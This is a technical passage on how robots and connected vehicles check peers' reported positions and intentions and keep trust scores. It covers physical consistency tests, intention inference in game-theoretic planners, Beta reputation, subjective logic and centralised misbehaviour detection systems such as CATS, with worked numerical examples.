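A could also wait for two failures in a row. If the errors were independent, an honest peer checked ten times a second would first fail twice in a row after about 42 seconds on average. In practice, a sensor that was wrong a tenth of a second ago is probably still wrong, so the improvement would be smaller. With the one-second checks of the example, waiting would also delay A's response to B from second 3 to second 4, when B is already 0.8 m ahead of its report.

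Adding up the errors over a window catches small, persistent discrepancies. If B is 0.15 m off at every check, each normalized squared error is 2.25 and passes, but ten add up to 22.5, which is above the 95% limit of 18.3 for a sum of ten. However, a badly calibrated camera on A would produce the same pattern.

Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, measured this delay in simulated platoons, groups of vehicles that use radio messages to follow each other closely. Their neural network classified messages in groups of five, at ten messages a second, so it produced a result only every half second. It usually detected a fault after about 0.25 s, which is the average wait if faults start at random within the half second. It raised no false alarms and missed 1.97% of the faults. When it detected a fault, the vehicles opened safe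 gaps and stopped relying on each other's messages. Franceschini and colleagues report that this cut the collision rate from 58% to 2%, although their rates for the eight fault types average only about 46% without the defence.

All the missed faults were replays, in which a vehicle sends data it has received from another vehicle. Replayed data looks realistic because it describes real driving. The network took about four seconds to detect three of the other replays. At 100 km/h, a car covers 110 m in that time, and the vehicles were only about 15 m apart. There were no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the leader's speed followed a smooth wave, so the test doesn't show how the detector would respond when an honest vehicle brakes abruptly.

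Slow sampling makes false alarms more likely. VeReMi contains only one message per second from each car, and a car can turn a corner between two messages. The physical rules of Ghiro and colleagues, used alone, flagged 9.5% of genuine messages and missed 13.6% of false ones. The researchers blame many of these errors on the one-second interval. Their later version classifies every message instead of every fifth.

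### When A cannot see B

If B drives behind a shelf, A has no measurement to compare with B's report, so it should not count the check as passed or failed. A can still keep a belief about B, but a vaguer one. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes a method that uses a vehicle's dynamics to draw a polygon around every position it could have reached. If B can drive forwards at up to 1.5 m/s, then after one second out of sight it could be anywhere along 1.5 m of its lane. Any report within that stretch passes, so the test can catch almost none of the false reports that fall there.

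A can also tell that B's reported position is wrong by seeing clearly that nothing is there, even if A has no idea where B is. To do this, A needs to know which places it can see. Hallyburton and Pajic estimate the visible area from each agent's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If a laser beam hits a truck, everything behind the truck is hidden from that agent. Their system collects the agents' reports of surrounding objects and penalises an agent for leaving out an object only if the object was inside that agent's visible area. Earlier methods often assumed that the visible area was a fixed circle, which would penalise honest agents for not reporting objects hidden behind trucks.

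The agents report these visible areas themselves, so a dishonest one could falsely claim that something was blocking its view. Hallyburton and Pajic did not test this. They expect such a lie to cause other disagreements, but those can arise only if other agents can see the same place.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, tested comparisons between robots with limited views. In their simulated warehouse, five robots reported the objects around them, and two of the five lied. Shelves and people often blocked the view. One method counted agreements and disagreements between robots that should have seen the same thing, and it accepted only 61.3% of the honest robots. A neural network that learned how to combine the same kinds of evidence accepted 92.0%. Of the robots the network accepted, 92.5% were honest, compared with 60% of all the robots.

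The network did much worse against cautious liars. In a separate, simpler simulation, the attackers preferred to invent objects that their neighbours already appeared to report, and to hide objects that few neighbours had reported. Of the robots that the network accepted, 86.5% were honest, barely more than the 85.1% from accepting everyone. These attackers produced few contradictions for any comparison to find. The method also starts every robot at a trust score of 0.5 and accepts all robots with at least 0.5, so a robot that nobody has been able to check counts as trustworthy.

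Radio measurements can fill some of the gaps. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes checks that use a signal's direction and its Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion. Another check, distance bounding, times how long a peer takes to answer. A peer can seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer, because its signal can't travel faster than light. *Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults* (2024) uses distances measured between robots to identify faulty or rogue members. One distance only places B somewhere on a circle around A, so a false position on the same circle would pass. With distances from several robots in different places, far fewer false positions would pass.

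### Errors that A and B share

The calculation of σ assumed that A's errors and B's are independent. Satellite positioning can easily break this assumption. Suppose interference shifts the computed positions of both robots 2 m to the east. A measures B's position relative to itself, adds its own wrong position and gets the same wrong position that B reports, so the discrepancy is zero.

This doesn't stop them from avoiding each other, since they have the distance between them right. But both may hit a wall even though their maps show it in the right place. A needs a reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a landmark its camera recognises.

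If A's estimate of its own position is off by 2 m and its peers' estimates are correct, every peer's report will seem to A to be 2 m off in the same direction. A should then suspect its own estimate before it distrusts the whole group. A detector that scores each peer separately would miss this pattern.

Sabet simulated corrupted satellite positions among drones and counted false clearances, where a drone concludes that the way is clear when it isn't, and false conflicts, where it detects a danger that doesn't exist. Drones that exchanged messages and limited their manoeuvres when position data were unreliable had 8,478 fewer false clearances (95% confidence interval 4,650 to 12,305) and 9,738 fewer false conflicts (5,334 to 14,143) than drones without the exchange. Both intervals are wide. Sabet attributes the reduction to the fact that the drones avoided acting aggressively on corrupted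 data, so it is evidence for caution more than for better detection.

### Testing a reported intention

The position test catches B only at second 3, when B is already 0.4 m ahead of its reported position. A might react sooner if it could tell that B was hurrying to cross first. A can't measure this intention, but it can calculate how B would move under different intentions and see which result best matches B's observed motion.

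Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, built a planner that compares a peer's report with what the peer does. Each agent broadcasts a cost function, a formula that gives every possible trajectory a number, and plans to keep its own cost low. In their driving simulations, the cost rises as a car moves further from its target position, heading and speed, and as it steers or accelerates more. A car with a high penalty for changing speed is less likely to let others in. A false report contains the wrong target or the wrong penalties.

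A cost function alone doesn't determine what a car will do, because its best trajectory depends on the other cars' trajectories. The receiver therefore solves a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which no agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own trajectory. The planner then repeats six steps.

1. **Plan.** The receiver solves the game with the intention it currently considers likeliest for the peer, and carries out the first part of its own trajectory.
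2. **Observe.** It records how all the agents actually moved.
3. **Solve the alternatives.** From the same starting point, it solves the game under the reported intention and under each alternative in a stored list.
4. **Score.** It gives each intention a disparity, d. For every time step and every part of the state, such as position or speed, it computes |predicted − observed| / |observed|, and adds up the results.
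5. **Weight.** It gives each intention a weight inversely proportional to its disparity: weight = (1/d) / (sum of 1/d over all intentions).
6. **Blend.** It mixes the weights with the previous likelihoods at a fixed rate γ: new likelihood = (1 − γ) × old likelihood + γ × weight.

Chahine and colleagues divide by the observed value so that all parts of the state count equally, but this doesn't work when the observed value is close to zero. If the predicted speed is 0.63 and the observed speed is 0.60, the relative error is 5%. If the predicted heading is 0.02 radians and the observed heading is 0.01, the relative error is 100%, although the difference is only about half a degree. The score for a car driving almost straight would therefore depend mostly on tiny differences in heading. Positions have a similar problem, because moving the origin of the map changes the score. Dividing by the expected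 error, as in the position test, would avoid both problems.

### How quickly the planner changes its mind

Suppose B reports that it will keep a steady speed, and the only alternative A considers is that B wants to cross first. The disparity is 0.6 for the report and 0.2 for the alternative. Their inverses are 1.67 and 5, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. A starts with full trust in the report and gets the same disparities at every update.

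| Updates | Likelihood of the report, rate 0.6 | Likelihood of the report, rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.496 |

A switches to the alternative when the report's likelihood drops below 0.5, which takes two updates at a rate of 0.6 and five at 0.2. If A updates every half second, it switches after 1 second at the higher rate and 2.5 seconds at the lower. Higher rates also make A more likely to switch because of one noisy observation.

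Chahine and colleagues call this a discrete Bayesian filter and treat the update as equivalent to Bayes' rule, but the two behave differently. Bayes' rule *multiplies* the old probability of each intention by the probability of the new observation under that intention, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An intention that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the planner observes. Because the planner starts with full trust in the report and none in the alternative, a real Bayesian filter would never switch to the alternative.

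With Bayes' rule, A also becomes more certain as evidence accumulates. If A started by considering both intentions equally likely and treated 0.25 and 0.75 as the relative probabilities of each observation, the probability it gives the report would fall to 0.4% after five observations. With blending, that probability levels off at 25%, no matter how often B contradicts its report.

The inverse weighting also doesn't model noise. Disparities of 0.006 and 0.002 give the same weights as 0.6 and 0.2, even though with the smaller disparities both intentions fit almost perfectly and the difference between them may be random.

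One practical advantage of blending is that it gives old observations less weight. If B honestly changes its intention after 50 consistent observations, a Bayesian filter that assumes intentions never change would need about 50 more before its estimate shifted to the new intention, while blending needs only a few. A Bayesian filter could adapt about as quickly if it allowed a small chance of a new intention at each step, but Chahine and colleagues set that chance to zero to keep their assumptions minimal.

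### The merging experiment

The main statistical test was a simulated lane merge with three cars. One car wanted to merge, and another broadcast that it would make room. This report was true in 100 runs and false in another 100, where the car intended to stay in its lane at the same speed. The researchers varied the starting positions and added 20% noise to the controls.

The experiment compared three planners. The first always treated the report as correct. The second ignored the report and chose between two stored predictions, that the car would keep its lane and speed or that it would accelerate. The third chose from the report and both stored predictions. A manoeuvre counted as risky if two cars came within 30% of the collision distance.

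| Planner | Risky, false report | Risky, true report | Risky, all runs | Crashes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the report | 16% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Ignores the report | 2% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Weighs the report | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Both crashes happened when the planner ignored a *true* report, and 2% of those runs ended in a crash. Always believing the report never caused a crash here, even when the report was false, but it led to many close encounters.

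The experiment gives good evidence that checking a report is safer than believing it blindly, with one risky run out of 200 instead of 16. It is less certain that checking is safer than ignoring reports, because the difference between one risky run and six could easily be chance.

It is also unclear how much of that advantage came from communication. The planner that ignored reports could not recognise that the car was making room, because its list of possible behaviours did not include this one. Adding it to the list might have prevented the crashes without any message. The report may help mainly by supplying a possibility missing from the receiver's list.

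The conditions were favourable in other ways. When the report was false, the list included the car's exact true cost function. The planners had the true cost functions of the other two cars. All the cars chose their trajectories with the same kind of planner, so the receiver's calculations described them well. A human driver, or a car from another manufacturer, would be harder to predict.

### When no stored intention is right

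Chahine and colleagues also tested a list of alternatives that did not include the exact truth. A slow car in the left lane reported that it would move to the right but intended to stay. The overtaking car considered three alternatives to this report. Two had the slow car staying in its lane, with a penalty for leaving the lane centre that was a quarter or a twentieth of the true value, and the third had it changing lanes at a third of its initial speed. The overtaking car avoided a collision only with an update rate of 0.8 or more. A rate of 0.6 had been enough for a smooth overtake when the exact truth was the only alternative. Approximate alternatives probably fit the motion less clearly, so the planner needs a higher rate to switch in time.

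The weights always add up to one, so they don't show whether any intention on the list predicts the peer's motion well. Disparities of 6 and 2 still give the second intention a weight of 75%, even though both predictions are poor. If the peer's motion also fails the position test's 3.84 limit under the best intention, A should treat the intention as unknown and keep its distance.

A longer list of intentions makes a good match more likely but takes more time to compute. With three cars, planning took 142 ms for one intention and 403 ms for three. With four cars and three intentions, it took almost 2.3 seconds, which is too slow for an intersection.

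Even with a perfect list of possible intentions, the receiver can't tell apart those that produce the same motion. Chahine and colleagues found that the likelihoods should settle before the cars begin to interact, partly because an interaction changes every car's motion and obscures the original intention. The receiver therefore has limited time in which the evidence is both available and useful.

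### Newer ways to infer intentions

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, replace the list with a continuous range of possible objectives. They train a neural network with a built-in game solver on recordings of interactions. The network learns which objectives would explain the observed motion, without needing labels for the drivers' true objectives. Once trained, it produces many samples of the other driver's possible objectives, which together show how uncertain the estimate is.

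Jain and colleagues compare keeping uncertainty about another car's objective with returning only the single best-fitting objective. When a car has just entered a junction, a method that returns one objective may predict with high confidence that the car will go straight, because nothing in its motion yet suggests a turn. Jain and colleagues report better inference and safer driving when the planner keeps the uncertainty.

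Their network also uses camera images, which help when there is little motion to observe, because an image may show a turn signal. But a turn signal is also a report that the other driver controls. If signals in the training data were nearly always honest, the network would learn to rely on them, and the receiver would again be trusting an unchecked message.

A planner also has to decide what to do while it is uncertain. After one update at a rate of 0.6, A gave B's report a likelihood of 0.55, and the planner by Chahine and colleagues would still act as if the report were true. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) plans for several intentions at once. The agent prepares a different continuation for each but begins with an action that suits all of them reasonably well. For A, this might mean slowing slightly until B's motion makes its intention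 clear. The method assumes that the agent will know the true intention after a certain time, which could be dangerous if B's intention stays unclear for longer.

A mismatch between report and motion may also come from the peer's mistaken view of the receiver. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) considers a human driver who misjudges the goals of the automated cars around them. In its simulations, automated cars that modelled this misjudgement always passed safely, while those that didn't often failed, even when the misjudgement was small. If B wrongly believes that A will stop, B may speed up without having lied.

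An honest agent can make its intention easier to infer. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025), each agent models how the other is learning about it. An agent can add a penalty to its own cost function for the difference between its true objective and the other's current estimate of that objective. It then chooses movements that correct the estimate, such as braking early to show that it will yield.

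The same ability would help a dishonest agent, which could choose movements that fit its false report. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) points out that false signals are easy to broadcast, while physical deception uses energy and has to obey the limits of motion. To make a false forecast convincing, B has to drive at the reported 1.0 m/s for as long as A is watching. To be at 4.8 m at second 4 with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, B has to speed up by about second 2.4. If B waits that long, A has at most 1.6 seconds to notice and respond.

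## Keeping a record of each peer's reliability

By second 4, robot B has passed two of robot A's position checks and failed two. A has to turn these results into a trust score to decide how much to rely on B's next report.

### From passes and failures to a score

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) shows how to compute a score from customers' ratings in online trade, and the same calculation works for robots. Suppose B passes each check independently with the same unknown probability p. Before A has any evidence, it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

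The probability of a particular sequence of r passes and s failures is p^r × (1 − p)^s. By Bayes' rule, A's belief in each value of p is now proportional to this product. Rescaling it so that the total probability is one gives the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The trust score is the mean of this distribution. Since the integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, the mean is

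An agent can measure a peer's reliability by counting how many of its checked reports were accurate (r) and how many were inaccurate (s). Suppose each report is accurate with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that all values of p are equally likely at the start. The probability that the peer's next report is accurate is then the integral of p^(r + 1)(1 − p)^s from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of p^r(1 − p)^s over the same range, which gives [(r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!] ÷ [r! s! / (r + s + 1)!] = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

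B's score is therefore 3/6 = 0.50, down from 3/4 = 0.75 after the first two checks. A peer that has passed its only check scores 2/3, so one lucky result can't produce a perfect score.

The score doesn't depend on how badly B failed, so an error of 0.8 m counts the same as one of 0.4 m. Jøsang and Ismail's formula also accepts fractions, so A could record a narrow failure as half a pass and half a failure. They also give more weight to ratings for valuable transactions, because a seller could otherwise build a record on trivial sales and then use it for one large fraud. In one case they describe, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales. Driving straight down an empty lane is the robot equivalent of a trivial sale, so A might give more weight to checks made when the two robots' paths cross.

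In practice, the results of checks on a peer are not independent, because one lasting sensor fault can cause many failures in a row. Spacing the checks further apart, or recording one result per plan, reduces this dependence.

### How quickly to forget

A peer's behaviour may change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ. Before recording each new result, A multiplies the old counts of passes and failures by λ. The table shows the effect of λ = 0.9.

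| Check | Result | Passes remembered | Failures remembered | Score | Score without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Pass | 1.9 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Fail | 1.71 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Fail | 1.54 | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

If B had failed the first two checks and passed the last two, its score would have been 0.53.

Forgetting makes more difference to a long record. Suppose a peer passes 100 checks and then starts to fail.

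| Forgetting factor | Score after 100 passes | Score after one failure | Failures in a row needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2 |

If A never discounts old checks, an attacker who takes over a reliable robot can exploit its high score for a long time. With a forgetting factor of 0.7, one false alarm lowers an honest robot's score by almost a quarter, and a 95% limit causes a false alarm in one of every 20 checks on an honest robot. Low factors also cap the score, because A never remembers enough passes to support a higher one. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a memory of about ten checks, so even a perfect peer can't score above 0.92.

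A also has to choose whether to discount old results after each new check or after each period of time. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) applies the forgetting factor once per time period. B's record therefore fades if A doesn't meet B for a month. That is reasonable, since B's sensors may have degraded. But a bad record also fades, so a dishonest peer can recover its score by staying away.

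### Losing trust faster than gaining it

The Beta model gives a pass and a failure equal weight. A designer can make trust easier to lose by counting each failure as, for example, three. B's score, computed without forgetting, then falls from 0.50 to 3/10 = 0.30.

Counting failed checks more heavily than passed ones makes sense if passes are easy to earn, or if relying on a false plan could cause a crash while unnecessary caution delays the agent by only a few seconds. It also lowers the scores of peers that alternate between honest and false reports. In the long run, a peer that fails a quarter of its checks would score 0.50, instead of the 0.75 it would score if passes and failures counted equally.

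However, the score then no longer estimates the probability that the peer will pass. An honest robot that fails 5% of its checks ends up with a score of 0.86 instead of 0.95, and false accusations count three times as much. It may be cleaner to weight passes and failures equally and require a higher score for riskier manoeuvres. For example, A could follow B if B's score is at least 0.6, but cross B's path only if it is at least 0.9.

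### "Unknown" and "half reliable"

B's score of 0.50 is the same as that of a robot A has never met. A third robot with 50 passes and 50 failures would also get 0.50. Subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain probabilities, keeps these cases apart. As Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015) describe it in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, an opinion about a yes-or-no question consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and a base rate, which is the probability assumed before any evidence. The counts of passes and failures translate directly:

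- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
- score = belief + base rate × uncertainty

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score, base rate 0.5 | Score, base rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B: 2 passes, 2 failures | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50 passes, 50 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

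A can respond differently to each. It should watch the newcomer more closely, because a few checks will change the newcomer's score a lot. It would learn little from more checks of the third robot.

The base rate is the prior for newcomers, and it matters most when peers rarely meet twice. In a warehouse where 19 of every 20 robots are reliable, 0.95 is the best estimate for a stranger, and using it lets new robots start work immediately. Jøsang and Haller suggest using the average score of the whole community for the base rate, so that it adjusts as the community changes.

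They also mention lowering the base rate to make entry harder. This helps if peers with bad records can return under new names, because a new name then starts with little trust. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can change identity. If certificates ensure this, there is little reason to penalize newcomers. A low base rate can also prevent a new robot from building a record, because nobody will deal with it. A can avoid this by checking a newcomer's reports without acting on them.

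### Weighing testimony

A may have met B only once, while another robot, C, has watched B for longer. C can tell A how many passes and failures it counted. A should discount this report according to C's own record. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, A multiplies C's belief and disbelief about B by A's belief in C, and the remainder becomes uncertainty.

Suppose C's testimony has been right eight times and never wrong, so A's belief in C is 8/10 = 0.8. C reports that B passed eight checks and failed none, which also gives a belief of 0.8. The discounted opinion has a belief of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an uncertainty of 0.36. Converting it back to counts gives 2 × 0.64 / 0.36 = 3.6 passes, so C's eight observations count for less than four of A's own. Adding these 3.6 passes to A's two passes and two failures raises B's score from 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.79 without the discount.

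This rule gives a complete stranger's testimony no weight. Jøsang and colleagues use a variant that multiplies by A's score for the witness instead of A's belief, so a stranger with a base rate of 0.5 gets half weight. This makes testimony useful sooner but is risky when strangers are easy to create. If ten strangers each claim that B failed eight checks, their testimony adds about 13 failures and B's score drops to 0.16.

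A should also keep C's record as a witness separate from C's record as a driver, because C may follow its own plans exactly and still have a badly calibrated camera. To score C as a witness, A can compare what C reported about B with A's own later experience of B, but A has to meet B before it can tell whether C was right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If C and another robot, D, both report eight passes, A may have 16 pieces of evidence or only eight. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, recommends adding the counts if the witnesses' evidence is independent and averaging them if the witnesses saw the same events, since the second report then adds no new evidence.

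If one witness has seen nothing, averaging its empty record with C's eight passes gives four, which halves the evidence. Jøsang therefore describes a weighted average in which a witness with no evidence has no influence.

To choose the right calculation, A needs the witnesses to report who made each observation and when, rather than only totals. A can then recognise that D is only repeating what C told it. Two cameras that recorded B at the same moment are a mixed case, because their measurement errors may be independent but they recorded the same behaviour.

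### When a majority misleads

If witnesses disagree, A can side with the majority. This works well when the witnesses are independent and usually right. If five independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. If all five rely on the same faulty satellite signal, they will be right or wrong together, so the majority is no more reliable than one witness.

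Majorities are especially unreliable about things that few agents can see. Suppose one car sees a pedestrian, but a truck blocks the view of three others. If those three report "no pedestrian", they outvote the only car that can see the pedestrian. They should report full uncertainty instead, which subjective logic allows.

### Revising trust after a disagreement

*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) combines a long-term record with a quick response to disagreement. Vehicles and roadside stations send observations through a broker, which the mobile network operator would run. The broker has access to every agent's permanent identity, while the agents see only pseudonyms.

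When agents that report on the same thing agree, the broker adds one favourable result to each agent's record. It gives less weight to repeated success within the same group, because members could otherwise build up each other's scores. It uses a dependence factor to split each set of evidence into independent and dependent parts, then adds the independent parts and averages the dependent ones. With a factor of 0.5, two sets of ten successes count as 15 instead of 20.

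If the reports conflict, the receiving vehicle notifies the broker. The broker temporarily revokes the certificates of everyone involved and works through six steps.

1. It discounts each report by the sender's trust score, the report's age and the distance from the place it describes.
2. It measures the conflict between each pair of reports, which is the difference between their probabilities multiplied by how certain both senders are. It links the pairs whose conflict is below a threshold. Each set of linked agents represents one version of events, and the broker keeps the largest set.
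3. It forms a reference opinion. If one agent in the set has links to all the others, the broker uses that agent's opinion. Otherwise it averages the set's opinions.
4. It measures the conflict between every report and the reference.
5. It classifies agents above the threshold as misbehaving. If several sets tied for largest, it chooses the reference that leaves the most agents classified as honest.
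6. It lowers its trust in the misbehaving agents. The agent furthest from the reference loses a share of its trust equal to its degree of conflict, and the others lose less.

In step 2, the broker counts all agents equally, whatever their reputation, so that a majority of agents with low reputations can expose a well-trusted one that has gone wrong. But this also lets a majority of attackers with low reputations discredit an honest agent. Müller and colleagues therefore assume that most agents in each area are honest. They also add a few hidden observers, which are trusted agents that measure what is happening but send nothing unless they detect a false report.

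The linking rule can fail when one agent is very uncertain. Suppose two agents are both 90% certain, but one puts the probability of a free gap in traffic at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Their conflict is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. A third agent that has seen almost nothing gives 0.5 with 10% certainty. Its conflict with each of the others is 0.04, so it has links to both and its opinion becomes the reference. With a threshold of 0.15, no agent counts as misbehaving, even though one of the first two must be badly wrong. The broker could avoid this by leaving very uncertain agents out of step 2.

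The printed formula for step 6 also needs correcting. It reduces belief, disbelief and uncertainty by the same share, so they no longer add up to one. The missing amount should presumably be added to disbelief. A misbehaving agent whose conflict is below average would even gain trust.

### How well the revision works

Müller and colleagues simulated an intersection where two cars gave the same false position to discredit a roadside station. With thresholds between 0.15 and 0.2, the mechanism detected the joint attack about 70% of the time and identified at least one attacker 80% of the time. The attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases. The attackers would have outnumbered the station two to one, but a third car that they didn't know about made the sides equal. The broker could then break the tie by comparing what each side reported about the third car's position.

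A larger simulation covered the traffic of Cologne, with 10% of agents misbehaving. When 10% of an honest agent's data was wrong, the mechanism flagged about 45% of misbehaving agents' reports and 10% of honest agents' reports. Müller and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the system checked each agent's reports in batches of three and excluded any agent with all three flagged. After 15 batches, or 45 reports, it would have removed 76.1% of the misbehaving agents and 1.49% of the honest ones.

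An honest agent has a 0.1% chance of exclusion in each batch, and this risk accumulates. After about 2,100 reports, or 35 minutes at one report a second, the same rule would have removed half of the honest agents. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, but a faulty reading often lasts for several reports. A system that excludes agents on such evidence needs a way to readmit them.

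### Combining reputation with majority evidence

*CATS* gives vehicles a way to regain trust. Each vehicle compares the objects that others report with what its own sensors show. It sends a central authority an upvote if they match and a downvote if they clearly don't. If it can't see the reported location, it doesn't vote. The authority places every vehicle in one of three states.

| State | Other vehicles use its data | It can vote |
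|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted | No, but they still check it | No |
| Banned | No, and it may not send any | No |

A vehicle becomes untrusted when its reputation falls below a threshold, set at 99.8% of the maximum in the simulations. Trust is therefore much easier to lose than to regain, but an untrusted vehicle can recover because others still check its data and vote on it.

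The authority divides time into 20-second windows and bans a vehicle only after downvotes in two different windows, so that one misread scene doesn't count as repeated misbehaviour. The first downvote gives the vehicle a yellow flag. Another in a later window, while that flag is still valid, brings a red flag and a ban. The owner can then have the vehicle inspected, or wait for the ban to expire, which takes longer for repeat offenders, and earn upvotes again.

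The authority writes each vehicle's state into its certificates, so receivers don't have to request it. Receivers also compare the data from trusted vehicles and discard what the minority reports. This majority check needs at least three vehicles that can detect the same object.

The simulations covered 700 seconds of rush hour in Berlin and Boston, with an average of over 27,000 vehicles on the road. Between 0.2% and 20% of vehicles misbehaved. Some had a broken sensor, sent bad data and downvoted everyone else, while others switched between good and bad data to avoid detection. On average, the system let through 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best method, which used reputation alone, but it blocked 4.2 times as many good ones. It banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds on average.

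The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the share of bad messages that got through in Boston when 5% of vehicles misbehaved and half of those had broken sensors.

| Part removed | Without it | Full system in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted state | 0.60% | 0.055% |
| Majority check | 0.068% | 0.037% |
| Reputation | 0.39% | 0.0002% |

The full system's results vary widely between tests, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful. *CATS* attributes most of its lead over pure reputation to the majority check, but removing that check less than doubled the number of bad messages, while removing the untrusted state increased it elevenfold. The untrusted state, which lets the system suspend a vehicle quickly on weak evidence without banning it, seems to matter more than the majority check.

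To limit false votes, a vehicle can vote on the same target only once per period and can downvote only one vehicle per period. A week is a sensible default for the period. Two colluding vehicles can still get an honest one banned by downvoting it in separate windows, but they then can't downvote anyone until well after the banned vehicle has returned. These limits make a sustained campaign difficult, but they don't prevent a single attack on a chosen vehicle.

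The simulations left out lost and delayed messages. In a separate mathematical model, the probability of a wrong driving decision is about 3 in 100 trillion if a vehicle uses shared data only when it has at least two trusted neighbours. The model assumes that the neighbours fail independently, so this figure would be far too low if a faulty software update reached many cars at once.

### Letting the score select a policy

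*A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2021) used subjective-logic scores to coordinate traffic. A central trust manager stores an opinion about each vehicle, which starts at full uncertainty with a base rate of 0.5. The manager adds together evidence from different periods, averages the opinions of observers who watched during the same period, and gives less weight to any observer it doesn't fully trust.

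Cheng and colleagues first applied this to platoons of ten vehicles with up to three attackers that injected false acceleration data. Each vehicle judged its neighbour by whether the reported spacing and speed matched the instructions and its own sensor readings, and whether the acceleration changed abruptly. The attackers' scores fell, but more slowly if they had a good history, as the Beta model predicts. When attackers with bad records behaved well, the one between two other attackers regained trust more slowly, because the manager discounted its neighbours' favourable opinions. An honest vehicle between two attackers would also gain trust more slowly. Cheng and colleagues say that the method detects attackers accurately, but they show only the scores over time, not a detection or false-alarm rate.

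At intersections, a vehicle's trust score can affect how much space and time is reserved for it. Each vehicle requests permission to cross from an intersection manager. The manager simulates the vehicle's path with a buffer of space and time around it, and refuses the request if the buffer overlaps another vehicle's. The standard method gives every vehicle the same small buffer, which is safe only if they all follow instructions. In the trust-aware version, a neural network chooses each buffer from the vehicles' routes and trust scores. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for small buffers and a penalty for collisions. Vehicles with low scores should get larger buffers and so wait longer for a gap.

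| Share of untrusted vehicles | Fewer collisions than with fixed buffers | Fewer collisions than with learned buffers that ignore trust |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 51% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% | 64% |
| 80% | 84% | 18% |
| 100% | 89% | 72% |

The last column measures what the trust scores add. The largest improvement came when every vehicle was untrusted, which is odd because the scores then have the least to distinguish. Some of the gain may come from differences between training runs. The comparison also omits how many vehicles got through, which matters because larger buffers reduce collisions but lengthen queues. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding small buffers, the network output large ones and there were no collisions.

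Giving the same scores to a learned traffic-light controller reduced collisions at every share of untrusted vehicles, some of which turned left from the right-hand lane. The lights prevented fewer collisions than the buffers did, probably because the controller was trained to optimize efficiency.

In the intersection system, a vehicle earns positive evidence only if it both follows its approved path and has no collision, so an honest vehicle could lose trust because another vehicle hit it.

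### Who should keep the record

| | Private record | Shared reputation | Central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The agent's own checks | Testimony, and a record of each witness | Votes tied to permanent identities |
| Delay | Several checks of each peer | One exchange of messages, if a witness has met the peer | Time to collect votes and send out the result |
| Exposure to collusion | None through testimony | High if strangers' testimony counts | Lower with vote limits, but everyone depends on the authority |

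A private record suits robots that share a warehouse every day. Starting from a base rate of 0.5, B's score reaches 0.9 after B passes eight checks in a row, which may take a few minutes. A private record is less useful in city traffic, where two cars may never meet again. A also can't tell from its own record whether a peer that is honest with it lies to others.

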